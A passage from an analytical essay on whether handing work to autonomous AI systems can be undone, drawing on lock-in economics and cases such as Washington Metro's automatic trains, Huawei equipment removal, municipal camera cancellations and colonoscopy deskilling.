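If the clerk approves a proposed $18 refund, the shop has a case and an acceptable decision. If the clerk lowers it to $9 because the customer broke one mug of a pair, the shop has a wrong answer and a better one for the same case, which is the most useful kind of example. A rejection shows only that $18 was wrong, not what would have been right. A recording of the clerk's screen adds the steps in between, such as checking whether the customer claimed last month. Training on these examples may let a model reproduce the clerk's judgement, including habits that the written policy leaves out. The model can't learn from anything the clerk knew but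 didn't act on in the software.

Corrections matter more when a job has many steps. Suppose a model learns only by copying recordings of an expert and goes wrong on 1% of the steps in situations like those recorded. After one mistake it is in a situation the expert never got into, so it has no example to follow and may keep going wrong. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that over a job of T steps with an error rate of ε, the expected number of bad steps can be as high as

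T² × ε

For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 25 bad steps, compared with half a step (T × ε) if mistakes didn't spread. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed in 2011 how to get close to the lower figure when single mistakes are easy to recover from. The learner does the job, the expert marks what it should have done at each point, and the learner trains on those corrections. This is close to what happens when an employee supervises an AI assistant. A firm that runs a supervised agent therefore gets better training data, as a by-product, than one that records its staff working unaided.

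In September 2025 Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, described how it trains a model on programmers' responses to its suggestions. The software suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. In the company's worked example, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions only when it estimates that chance at more than 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

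Other companies have sought such records. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so that its agents could learn to do office work. Wired had reported in January that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs to help it compare agents with people. In August 2025 Anthropic asked individual users of Claude, including Claude Code, to choose whether it could train on their sessions, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The change did not apply to business customers' data.

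How much sooner these records make a handoff possible depends on how well people supervised the system. If approval fatigue leads people to stop reading the prompts, a model trained on their approvals would learn that dangerous commands are acceptable. The contract determines who owns the records, and the owner may not be the firm whose staff did the work. A supplier that trains a model on corrections from a thousand shops can sell it to a shop that never employed a clerk. Supervised use then brings the handoff forward for everyone, so early adopters gain no lead.

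The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general reported in July 2026 that one agreement let Flock use anonymised footage for "training of machine learning algorithms", Gioino writes. Another let the company keep data for five years and use it for any purpose, although Flock's standard policy was to keep data for 30 days. The department has since drafted terms that would stop any vendor from using city data to train or improve AI.

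### Where people stopped the new use

Los Angeles let its agreement with Flock lapse on July 11 and suspended its use of 138 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. Many smaller places went further. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, counted 284 local governments that had cancelled or declined to renew contracts between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. Its count leaves out places that switched suppliers or only paused. Secure Justice, an Oakland anti-surveillance group, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, TechSpot reports.

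Most of the September and October decisions in the Institute's list ended a contract early, so the time left on the contracts evidently didn't stop these governments from cancelling. Officials cited privacy, misuse in other towns, cost and residents' complaints. Some covered the cameras with bags until someone could take them down. Englewood, Colorado, also rejected replacement cameras from another company, which suggests that its council objected to what the cameras do as well as to the supplier.

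Data sharing made the network valuable, but it also contributed to some governments' decisions to leave. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the tool was "less useful" once other governments had left. Hutto, Texas, left because agencies that searched its data weren't bound by its police department's policies.

Cancelling a contract doesn't always switch off the cameras. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, reports that police departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests to take them down. Other agencies may also still hold copies of the records. The number of cancellations is small beside the 5,000 communities Flock claimed in August, when Langley said it was gaining customers ten times as fast as it lost them. But in December Flock announced 391 job cuts, 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than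 it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). It is making its drone business, the fastest-growing part of the company, a separate brand.

The cameras were stopped by a body that had to keep approving them, answered to residents who could vote, and could easily do without them, since police could still investigate crimes without plate readers, as most had done a few years earlier. The rules written when the cameras were installed had much less effect. Austin, Texas, had a seven-day deletion rule, but the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* warned that vague wording in the contract might let Flock keep and share some data for longer.

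Each household decides whether to install a Ring camera, so no council votes on them. Laws have limited the cameras more than collective refusal has. Strict biometric laws keep Ring from offering its face-scanning feature, Familiar Faces, in places such as Illinois, Texas and Portland, according to Geekspin's *Amazon Ring doorbells now scan faces at your door*. In a lawsuit over the feature, Amazon and Ring argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the cameras processed the plaintiffs' faces, and that broader state laws can't create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery (2026), *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). If the court agrees, visitors in states without a specific biometric law will have little legal protection.

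Illinois's 2008 law also figured in the largest reversal. It lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and in February 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook. That November the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition and delete the templates, numerical descriptions of faces, of more than a billion people. It kept the photos, from which software can compute new templates, so the deletion was less of an obstacle to resuming face recognition than it seemed. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

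Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, an organisation has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards. A shop that collected photos of broken mugs to settle refunds could argue that training a model to settle refunds is a closely linked purpose. It would find it much harder to justify selling the same records to insurers as a measure of how careful each customer is.

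This test is better at detecting function creep than a handoff from people to software. A refund has the same purpose whether a clerk or software issues it, so the rule on purposes alone would rarely prevent the switch, although the regulation separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect people. Legislators can also change the purpose. The EU built Eurodac, a fingerprint database that began operating in 2003, to determine which country should handle an asylum claim. A later regulation gave police investigating serious crimes access to it from 2015.

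Deletion is harder to get round than a policy, because a future manager can rewrite a policy but can't search deleted records. Lartey describes an order by Missouri's governor that makes police delete plate records within 30 days unless an investigation needs them, and a Wyoming bill that would set the limit at three minutes. Flock now recommends seven days, but each customer's contract sets the actual limit. Under the Wyoming bill, a camera could still alert police to a passing stolen car, but nobody could later use its records to work out where an ordinary driver had been that month or to train a model on a year of everyone's movements.

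## What lock-in means and where it comes from

Hundreds of local governments dropped Flock's cameras, many before their contracts ran out. Premise 3 holds that a handoff to an autonomous system would be much harder to undo. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why people keep some technologies long after the original reason for choosing them has gone. Their work helps show what would have to be true of autonomous systems for the premise to hold.

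Path dependence means that earlier choices affect how practical or appealing later ones are. Lock-in is a state in which no party finds it worthwhile to switch alone, even if an alternative would serve them all better. Railway track is an example of both. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains that the rails lie 4 feet 8.5 inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred a wider track. The width has outlasted the first rails and wagons because replacement wagons must fit the existing track, and new lines copy the width of the lines they join. Spain still has a different width from France because a conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

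Durable equipment also discourages switching, as on the Paris lines that RATP recently renewed for use with drivers. But this obstacle lasts only as long as the equipment, and Puffert considers it the least interesting kind of path dependence. The track width, by contrast, has lasted longer than any equipment built to it.

### Arthur's two technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-types, prefer A, and half, the S-types, prefer B. The more people have already adopted a technology, the more both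 types gain from choosing it, for example because its makers have learned from earlier customers how to improve it.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the gains per earlier adopter. An R-type gives up A when B's payoff is higher, which happens when

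n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

Suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. They switch to B once its lead exceeds (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20 adopters. If S-types have the opposite preferences, they switch to A at the same lead:

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | S-type's payoff from A | S-type's payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
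| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| 60 | 30 | 14 | 13 | A |

While the lead is small, every R-type chooses A and every S-type chooses B, so the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a tally of coin tosses. Eventually one option's lead passes 20. From then on both types choose the leader, and its lead can only grow. With these figures, lock-in takes 441 adopters on average, if people who find A and B equally attractive follow their type's original preference.

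Early chance can therefore decide which technology wins. At the start, A and B are equally likely to win. If the first ten people to arrive all happen to be R-types, A's chance rises to 74%, although neither the technologies nor anyone's tastes have changed. Preferences still affect the odds. If R-types preferred A by 3 points instead of 2, A would win about 60% of the time from an even start.

Small incentives soon stop working after lock-in. When A's lead has just reached 21, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade an S-type to choose B. After another 100 adopters choose A, the payment would have to exceed 10.

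None of this happens unless returns rise with use. With constant returns (r and s are zero), R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of the total, and the market approaches an even split. With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. If A gets too far ahead, R-types start choosing B, which shrinks the lead. The market again ends up near an even split, whatever order people arrive in. If returns rise for a while and then level off, both technologies may survive.

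Lock-in also depends on how people choose. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010, *Competing Technologies*) simulated the model with 10,000 adopters. When people couldn't notice market-share differences below 5% and followed their own taste, lock-in disappeared in nine of ten runs. But once technology A had locked in, it stayed locked in even when B was made ten times more attractive in itself and A ten times less. The market returned to balance when one group of adopters stopped gaining from other people's use. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009, *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*) argue from a mathematical model that a third influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions, can also break a lock-in.

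### Lock-in to the worse technology

Arthur gave a second example, in which everyone has the same tastes but people adopt the technology with the lower total benefit. Each adopter of A gets a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and each adopter of B gets 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, since 10 is more than 4, and each later person has even more reason to do the same. A hundred adopters of A get 1,495 in total, but they would have gotten 1,885 if they had all chosen B. This happens even though each person chooses the better option available at the time.

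The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody would profit from preventing this. Suppose a company owns B and knows these payoffs. If nobody has adopted A yet, the company must pay the first person just over 6 to choose B, the next just over 5.7, and so on until, after 20 adopters, people choose B without being paid. The payments add up to about 63, far less than the 390 that the hundred adopters would gain, and the company could recover the money by charging more later. They conclude in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that markets tend to avoid bad lock-in if people can foresee the payoffs and coordinate, through prices or otherwise. Defenders of the theory answer that people usually can't foresee the payoffs of a new technology.

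The debate over lock-in was mostly about typewriters. The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers chose the QWERTY layout partly because it reduced jamming on an early machine. Better machines soon solved that problem, but by then typing schools and manuals were teaching eight-finger typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had those machines. In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a rival layout, and David repeated a claim that an office would recover the cost of retraining its typists on it within ten days.

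In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis examined typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The experiments behind the largest claims for Dvorak were dubious, and the better studies put its advantage at between 2% and 6%, too little to justify retraining. Puffert accepts that point but notes that they never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY to win, and he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The evidence doesn't support most of the loss that David claimed, but his explanation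 of how an early lead grew remains plausible.

Britain's small coal wagons are better evidence of a real loss. Mines and other private owners held many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert describes, large modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, which no single owner could bring about. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines following the Second World War. The obstacle was ownership rules that had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, since the wagons were easy enough to scrap.

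### Three degrees of path dependence

In the 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. The table applies them to a refund desk that has made a handoff that would now be costly to undo.

| Degree | Definition | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| First | An earlier choice constrains later ones, but no better choice was available | The software does the job well, and the shop would choose it again |
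| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | Fraudsters find a trick that no test could have revealed |
| Third | People knew of a better, achievable alternative and didn't take it | Shops knew that they would all do better if they kept clerks for large refunds and could have agreed to do so, but never did |

They count only the third degree as a market failure. If an agreement would have cost the shops more than it was worth to them, the outcome isn't inefficient on this view, even if the shops regret it.

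Premise 3 requires only that a handoff be hard to undo, which can be true in all three cases. Liebowitz and Margolis and their opponents mostly disagree about whether the result is bad and whether anyone could have prevented it. Their disagreement matters more for premise 4, because a rule that stops first-degree path dependence does harm.

The second degree probably fits the worry about AI best, since a firm that has never run an autonomous system can't know how it will fail. But the firm can recognize that uncertainty when it decides. If keeping two clerks in practice would cost little and let the firm switch back, it has a better option at that point, and skipping the precaution comes close to the third degree.

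Puffert points out another difficulty: the three degrees compare total benefits, so they don't account for who gains and who loses. A handoff that saves shops a lot of money but leaves a few honest customers without refunds could count as first-degree, with no inefficiency.

### Momentum and institutions

Two further theories place the resistance to change in organisations and politics. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks, argued in *Technological Momentum* (1994) that a large technical system includes companies, engineers, regulators and training schools as well as machines. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, more of them have skills, jobs and investments that depend on it, and it shapes society more than society shapes it. One of his examples is the dam that the US government began at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War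 to power the production of explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years over its use until it became part of a regional power programme in the 1930s. Hughes thought people could still change an old system, but that doing so takes much more force than changing a new one.

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) applies the economists' theory to institutions and gives four reasons to expect more lock-in in politics than in markets. Political action pays off only if many others join in. Formal rules bind everyone and are hard to escape. People in power can use that power to change the rules in their own favour. And politics is so complicated that it is hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. The usual corrections are also weaker, since a bad agency has no competitor, politicians look ahead only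 to the next election, and the designers of institutions often make them hard to change on purpose. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, adds that the codes and channels through which an organisation's members communicate resemble durable equipment.

By these accounts, a tax office that lets software decide claims could find it harder to go back to having people decide than a shop would, because the shop's customers can buy elsewhere if its software treats them badly.

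### Lock-in to a protocol and lock-in to autonomy

The Model Context Protocol fits Arthur's model well. Each new user gives developers more reason to write connectors for it, which attracts more users. But an office that uses the protocol gains from its spread whether it employs a clerk or leaves the work to an autonomous system, so it doesn't follow that autonomy is locking in.

A version of the model makes this exact. Let N be the number of organisations on the protocol and m the gain from each one. Let n be the number that already run autonomous systems, and g the extra value that each of those gives to autonomous operation over supervised operation. The payoffs before these gains are v_S for supervised operation and v_A for autonomous operation:

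Supervised: v_S + m × N

Autonomous: v_A + m × N + g × n

The difference between them is v_A − v_S + g × n. The protocol's term, m × N, cancels out, so even if every firm adopted the protocol, the choice between supervised and autonomous operation would stay the same. If g is 0.1, a firm that prefers supervision by 2 points hands off control once more than 20 others have done so. If g is zero, other firms' handoffs don't affect its choice.

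The shop might still hand off because better models raise v_A. If thousands of firms do that, they are adopting a better product, and they could return to supervision if the product got worse. Lock-in between firms requires g to be above zero. Supervised operation may also improve as more firms use it, for example through better review tools when more firms employ reviewers, and g is what remains after subtracting those gains.

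An important limitation of Arthur's model is that its adopters choose once and keep their choice, whereas a software shop can restore its approval gate at any time unless something else prevents it.

### How autonomy could gain value with use

Pressure from faster rivals is the most familiar possibility. If most shops refund customers within seconds, a shop that takes a day looks slow and may lose sales. Adopters here harm each other instead of helping each other, but each new handoff still makes supervision less attractive. The pressure is strong only where customers care about the delay. Few people choose a shop by how fast it refunds a cracked mug, but a supplier that takes a day to quote a price may lose the order.

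How far such pressure spreads can depend on very few firms. Suppose one shop out of 100 hands off control regardless of what others do, a second does so once one rival has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up handing off control. If the second shop instead waits for two rivals, only the first hands off control and the other 99 keep their clerks. The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed this kind of threshold analysis in the 1970s. It means that two industries with almost identical firms could end up with opposite outcomes, so we couldn't infer from widespread autonomy that most firms had wanted it.

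Autonomy may also gain value, mainly within individual firms, as they redesign their work for machines. Once a refund desk has no queue, drafts or review screen, for example, a clerk has nothing to approve. The volume of work can also grow beyond what any staff could review. Schieferdecker (2026) warns in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that agents may produce software faster than people can check that it is correct and secure. To restore human review, a company in that position would have to produce less software or accept long delays.

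Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices kept it because typists knew it. A similar feedback works in reverse when firms replace staff with autonomous systems. If most shops stop employing refund clerks, fewer people will learn the work, and a shop that wants its clerks back will find few to hire. Each firm that hands over the work therefore makes it harder for the others to return to human staff. The effect should be weak for refunds, which a new clerk can learn to handle in days, and stronger for work that takes years to learn, such as reading medical scans.

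Agents that deal with other agents come closest to the network effects in Arthur's model. A purchasing agent that asks ten suppliers for prices and decides within a minute gains nothing from a supplier whose clerk answers the next day. As more buyers use such agents, a supplier gains more from answering automatically. The strength of this effect depends partly on how people design the connections between agents. Model Context Protocol servers can already pause a job to ask for input, so a supplier's system could in principle wait for a person to answer, though buyers would decide whether their agents wait too.

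All four mechanisms are plausible, but researchers have not yet estimated g for any of them. Claude Code's change of default doesn't help estimate it, because Anthropic changed the setting for everyone at once and users did not need to respond to each other.

### Hila's model of delegation

Angjelin Hila of the University of Texas at Austin has proposed a version of the model for AI use. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, replaces the fixed preference with quality divided by effort:

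U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r × n_A

U_A is what a person gets from path A, which here means delegating work to AI. P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort required, and r is the coordination gain from each of the n_A people on the same path. In the original model, a technology gets better as more people use it. Hila instead assumes that quality eventually falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results. Each person may still have reason to delegate even as the results get worse for everyone.

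An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a person who checks everything gets results of quality 90 for an effort of 10, which gives 90 / 10 = 9, and a person who delegates gets quality 80 for an effort of 2, which gives 80 / 2 = 40. If r is 0.1, 100 other people delegate and nobody else checks, the coordination gain alone is 0.1 × 100 = 10, more than the 9 from checking. The model then predicts that people would go on delegating even if the quality fell to zero.

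That prediction depends heavily on dividing quality by effort, which makes a result of any quality look excellent if it takes almost no effort. A business that loses money on every bad refund wouldn't value its work that way. If utility is quality minus effort, the same figures give 80 for checking and 78 for delegating. As before, people prefer to delegate once more than 20 others do, but now they return to checking if the quality of delegated work falls far enough. With 100 others delegating, they return when quality drops below 72.

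The coordination gain raises the same problem as the protocol's success. If people gain from using the same AI tools as their colleagues, careful and careless users gain equally, so the gain doesn't affect the choice between checking and delegating. Hila's argument requires a gain that only people who don't check receive, such as keeping up with colleagues who produce more. Hila also offers no measurements of falling quality, and better models could raise quality while people's own judgement declines.

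Hila considers outcomes other than lock-in. A lasting minority of users who insist on checking could prevent lock-in, and institutions could require people to disclose their use of AI and submit to audits. Even full delegation may be unstable, since accumulated errors could eventually drive people away from it.

### Vendors, stored knowledge and software production

Recent work on lock-in in AI deals mostly with dependence on suppliers. Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* (2026) that the leading models are so similar, and so easy to swap, that competition will push their prices towards the cost of running them. AI companies can avoid this by selling products in which something accumulates.

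An agent accumulates state: its memory of past conversations, the customer's uploaded documents and the indexes for searching them, and custom skills, tests and workflows. A customer can replace the model in an afternoon, but can lose all of this by changing products. Staff also learn one supplier's tools and may forget how to do the work unaided. The extreme case is an agent that works with every team in a company. Anthropic designed Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, to do this. Narayanan and Kapur write that such an agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless its maker builds in a way to move what it has learned.

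They also give reasons for doubt. Large customers will demand portability before they sign, most business data still sits in other companies' systems, and open standards may keep the software that coordinates agents easy to replace. Attempts to build marketplaces around AI products, such as OpenAI's GPT store, have so far produced little lock-in.

Schieferdecker, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, describes a related dependence among organisations that use agents to write software. An organisation can depend on a supplier for a finished system or for the infrastructure that runs it. With agents, it can also depend on a supplier for the ability to make and change software at all, because its instructions, tests, stored context and staff skills are tailored to that supplier's models. She calls this software production lock-in. Her argument is largely conceptual, and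 its strongest support comes from older research on cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces and poor portability made it hard for customers to switch suppliers.

Both kinds of dependence can exist without a handoff, but they matter for autonomy when the stored state contains knowledge that employees used to have. Suppose the refund agent has learned over three years which couriers break mugs and which customers send the same photo twice, and nobody has written this down. The shop would need that knowledge as much to bring back its clerks as to switch suppliers.

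The usual remedy for vendor lock-in would help one of those two shops more than the other. A rival's agent may be able to use exported memory files and search indexes that a new clerk could not make sense of. A shop that hires a clerk needs written reasons for its decisions and someone who still understands them. Schieferdecker's proposals address both cases. She recommends open standards and interoperable tools so that organisations can change suppliers, and she wants them to train people who can specify what software should do and judge independently whether agents have done it.

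## What it costs to go back

To undo a handoff, an organisation may have to switch off the autonomous mode, replace equipment, and restore people's ability to do the work. Premise 3, that a handoff is costly to undo, can be true of one of these and false of another. At a refund desk, a programmer can put the approval gate back in a minute. If the shop has since scrapped the screen where clerks read the cases, rebuilding it may take weeks. If the clerks have left, the gate is useless until the shop hires and trains new ones.

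### Switching off Washington's automatic trains

The metro in Washington, DC, opened in 1976 with trains that accelerated and braked by themselves while an operator sat in the cab. In June 2009 one of these trains ran into the back of a stationary train on the Red Line. The crash killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and injured 80.

A faulty track circuit caused the collision. Track circuits use a current in the rails to detect trains, and this one showed the track as empty while a train was standing on it. *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (Vantuono, 2025) quotes the official accident report, which found that the control system commanded the moving train to go at 55 mph and was still sending that command when the train hit the one ahead.

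Metro switched off automatic driving, and operators drove the trains by hand for the next 15 years. Manual driving didn't repair the circuit, and Railway Gazette reports that Metro also had to replace older track circuits with a more reliable model, follow the manufacturers' maintenance schedules and give its controllers new tools for detecting trains.

The switch to manual driving needed no new trains or drivers, because the operators were already in the cabs, but it made journeys slower. Trains under automatic control can now reach 75 mph on some stretches, up from a limit of 59 mph, and a trip along the whole Red Line takes eight minutes less.

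Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on December 15, 2024, and trains soon began to overrun, stopping past the correct point at the platform. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update*, from the authority that runs the metro, gives the Red Line figures:

| Period | Red Line overruns | At Judiciary Square station |
|---|---|---|
| December 15 to January 15 | 84 | 9 |
| January 16 to February 15 | 69 | 20 |
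| February 16 to March 15 | 46 | 16 |
| March 16 to April 5 (three weeks) | 13 | 2 |

The total by April was about 220 overruns, according to The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper. The whole network had 144 in 2023, when operators drove, so the operators had been much better at stopping in the right place than the restored system was at first.

In early April the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, whose agreement Metro needed, refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines. The commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the reason, which was that Metro hadn't adequately identified and dealt with the causes of the overruns. Engineers traced the problem at Judiciary Square to one series of railcars that misread the trackside markers. Metro said the fault was unrelated to the system that keeps trains apart.

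The commission changed its position on May 20, and automatic driving began on the Green and Yellow lines three days later. Those lines had 25 overruns in the first ten days, fewer than the Red Line at the same stage, but Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported that the commission wanted more testing to find the cause. The Blue, Orange and Silver lines followed on June 15. The Red Line looked much better by then. WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025) counted 1,158,288 automatic stops by June 3, with 99.98% of them at the right mark.

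The 2009 reversal was probably so easy because every train still had an operator in the cab who could drive. Metro's current rules keep operators in practice by having them drive in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when crews are working on the line. On May 30, 2025, Washington Metrorail Safety Commission inspectors rode Blue Line trains that operators were driving by hand on track shared with automatic Yellow Line trains, according to the commission's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025).

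RATP gave up these advantages on Line 1 of the Paris metro when it bought trains without cabs and the line's drivers moved to other jobs or retired. Driverless trains often carry a small control panel that lets staff move a stranded train to the next station, but staff couldn't run a normal service that way. If RATP stopped trusting its train control system, it would have to find hundreds of drivers and trains with cabs. It would almost certainly close the line or run fewer trains while engineers repaired the system. So the operator of a driverless metro is more likely to fix its automation than to abandon it, even after an accident as bad as Washington's.

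Washington's Metro also left most of its automation equipment in place when it switched automation off, and a later management used it again. In WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025), Paul Smith, the commission's director of systems engineering, described the Red Line's system as 1960s technology that Metro had "reactivated". Switching a system off is therefore not enough to ensure that a handoff is undone for good.

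### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

An organisation that undoes a handoff can usually keep its equipment, since the supervised and autonomous modes share most of it. It has to replace equipment if the handoff involved a redesign that left no place for a person, as in Paris, or if it no longer trusts the equipment. A large American programme, though unrelated to autonomy, shows what replacing distrusted equipment can cost.

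Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the US government pays telephone and internet carriers to remove equipment that it considers a national security risk, mainly from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. The FCC could therefore at first promise carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

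In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the agency has since repaid the loan from an auction of radio spectrum. Carriers with up to two million customers then had until May 8, 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June they had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Most of the others had extensions. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May. Work was still going on in late August, when the FCC reminded carriers that their next progress reports were due in September.

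Money was the carriers' main obstacle until 2025, and since then they have had practical problems. About 35% of those reporting in spring 2026 had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% half a year earlier. About 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or site access. Carriers mentioned longer delivery times, higher prices and more competition for the same equipment. A shared deadline probably made this worse by sending many carriers to the same suppliers at once. Firms might compete for experienced staff in the same way if they all had to take back control from autonomous systems in the same month, for example after someone found a flaw in a widely used model.

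Congress chose the $1.9 billion budget before the carriers had submitted their estimates, so the gap between that budget and the later estimate reflects a poor guess by Congress, not work that ran over budget. The programme also deals with radio masts in remote places, where snow can hinder the work in a way that it wouldn't hinder the processing of refunds.

Replacing a system is expensive when the service has to keep running during the switch. The local governments that cancelled their plate cameras could do without them, but a rural carrier can't leave its customers without a phone signal while it waits for new equipment. The same problem would arise with a hospital's monitoring system or a metro's train control, but much less with software that drafts emails.

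### The models that vanished for 19 days

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions without explaining them, and access returned on July 1.

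Customers still had the same files, connections and agent software, and Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so anyone who had moved work to Fable 5 could go back to the model they had used the week before. Fable 5 later returned with new guardrails and limited access. Developers tested it to see what had changed and had mixed reactions (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*).

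The withdrawal was a mild test of dependence because it came only three days after launch. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 by then, and everyone still knew how to do without it. Firms would find it much harder to give up a model they had used for two years and whose predecessors no longer existed.

The withdrawal also didn't undo any handoffs. If a shop had been letting an agent running on Fable 5 send refunds without approval, it could have switched the agent to an older model after June 12 and kept sending refunds the same way. The common connections that let a customer replace a lost supplier also let an autonomous system keep running when it loses its model. A government that wants people back in charge of refunds would have to regulate the approval step, because taking away one model changes only how well the software does the job.

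As a partial exception, the firm may have to bring its reviewers back if the replacement is weak enough. For example, a developer who had to go back to a model too old for Claude Code's auto mode would have to answer permission prompts again or turn the checks off altogether.

### Doctors' skill with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. One standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a common growth of this kind.

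*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations, from the first three months after the software arrived, with examinations from the three months before. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

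The doctors had used the software for only a few months, and one would expect them to be least at risk. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, or the new patients might have had fewer adenomas. The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own.

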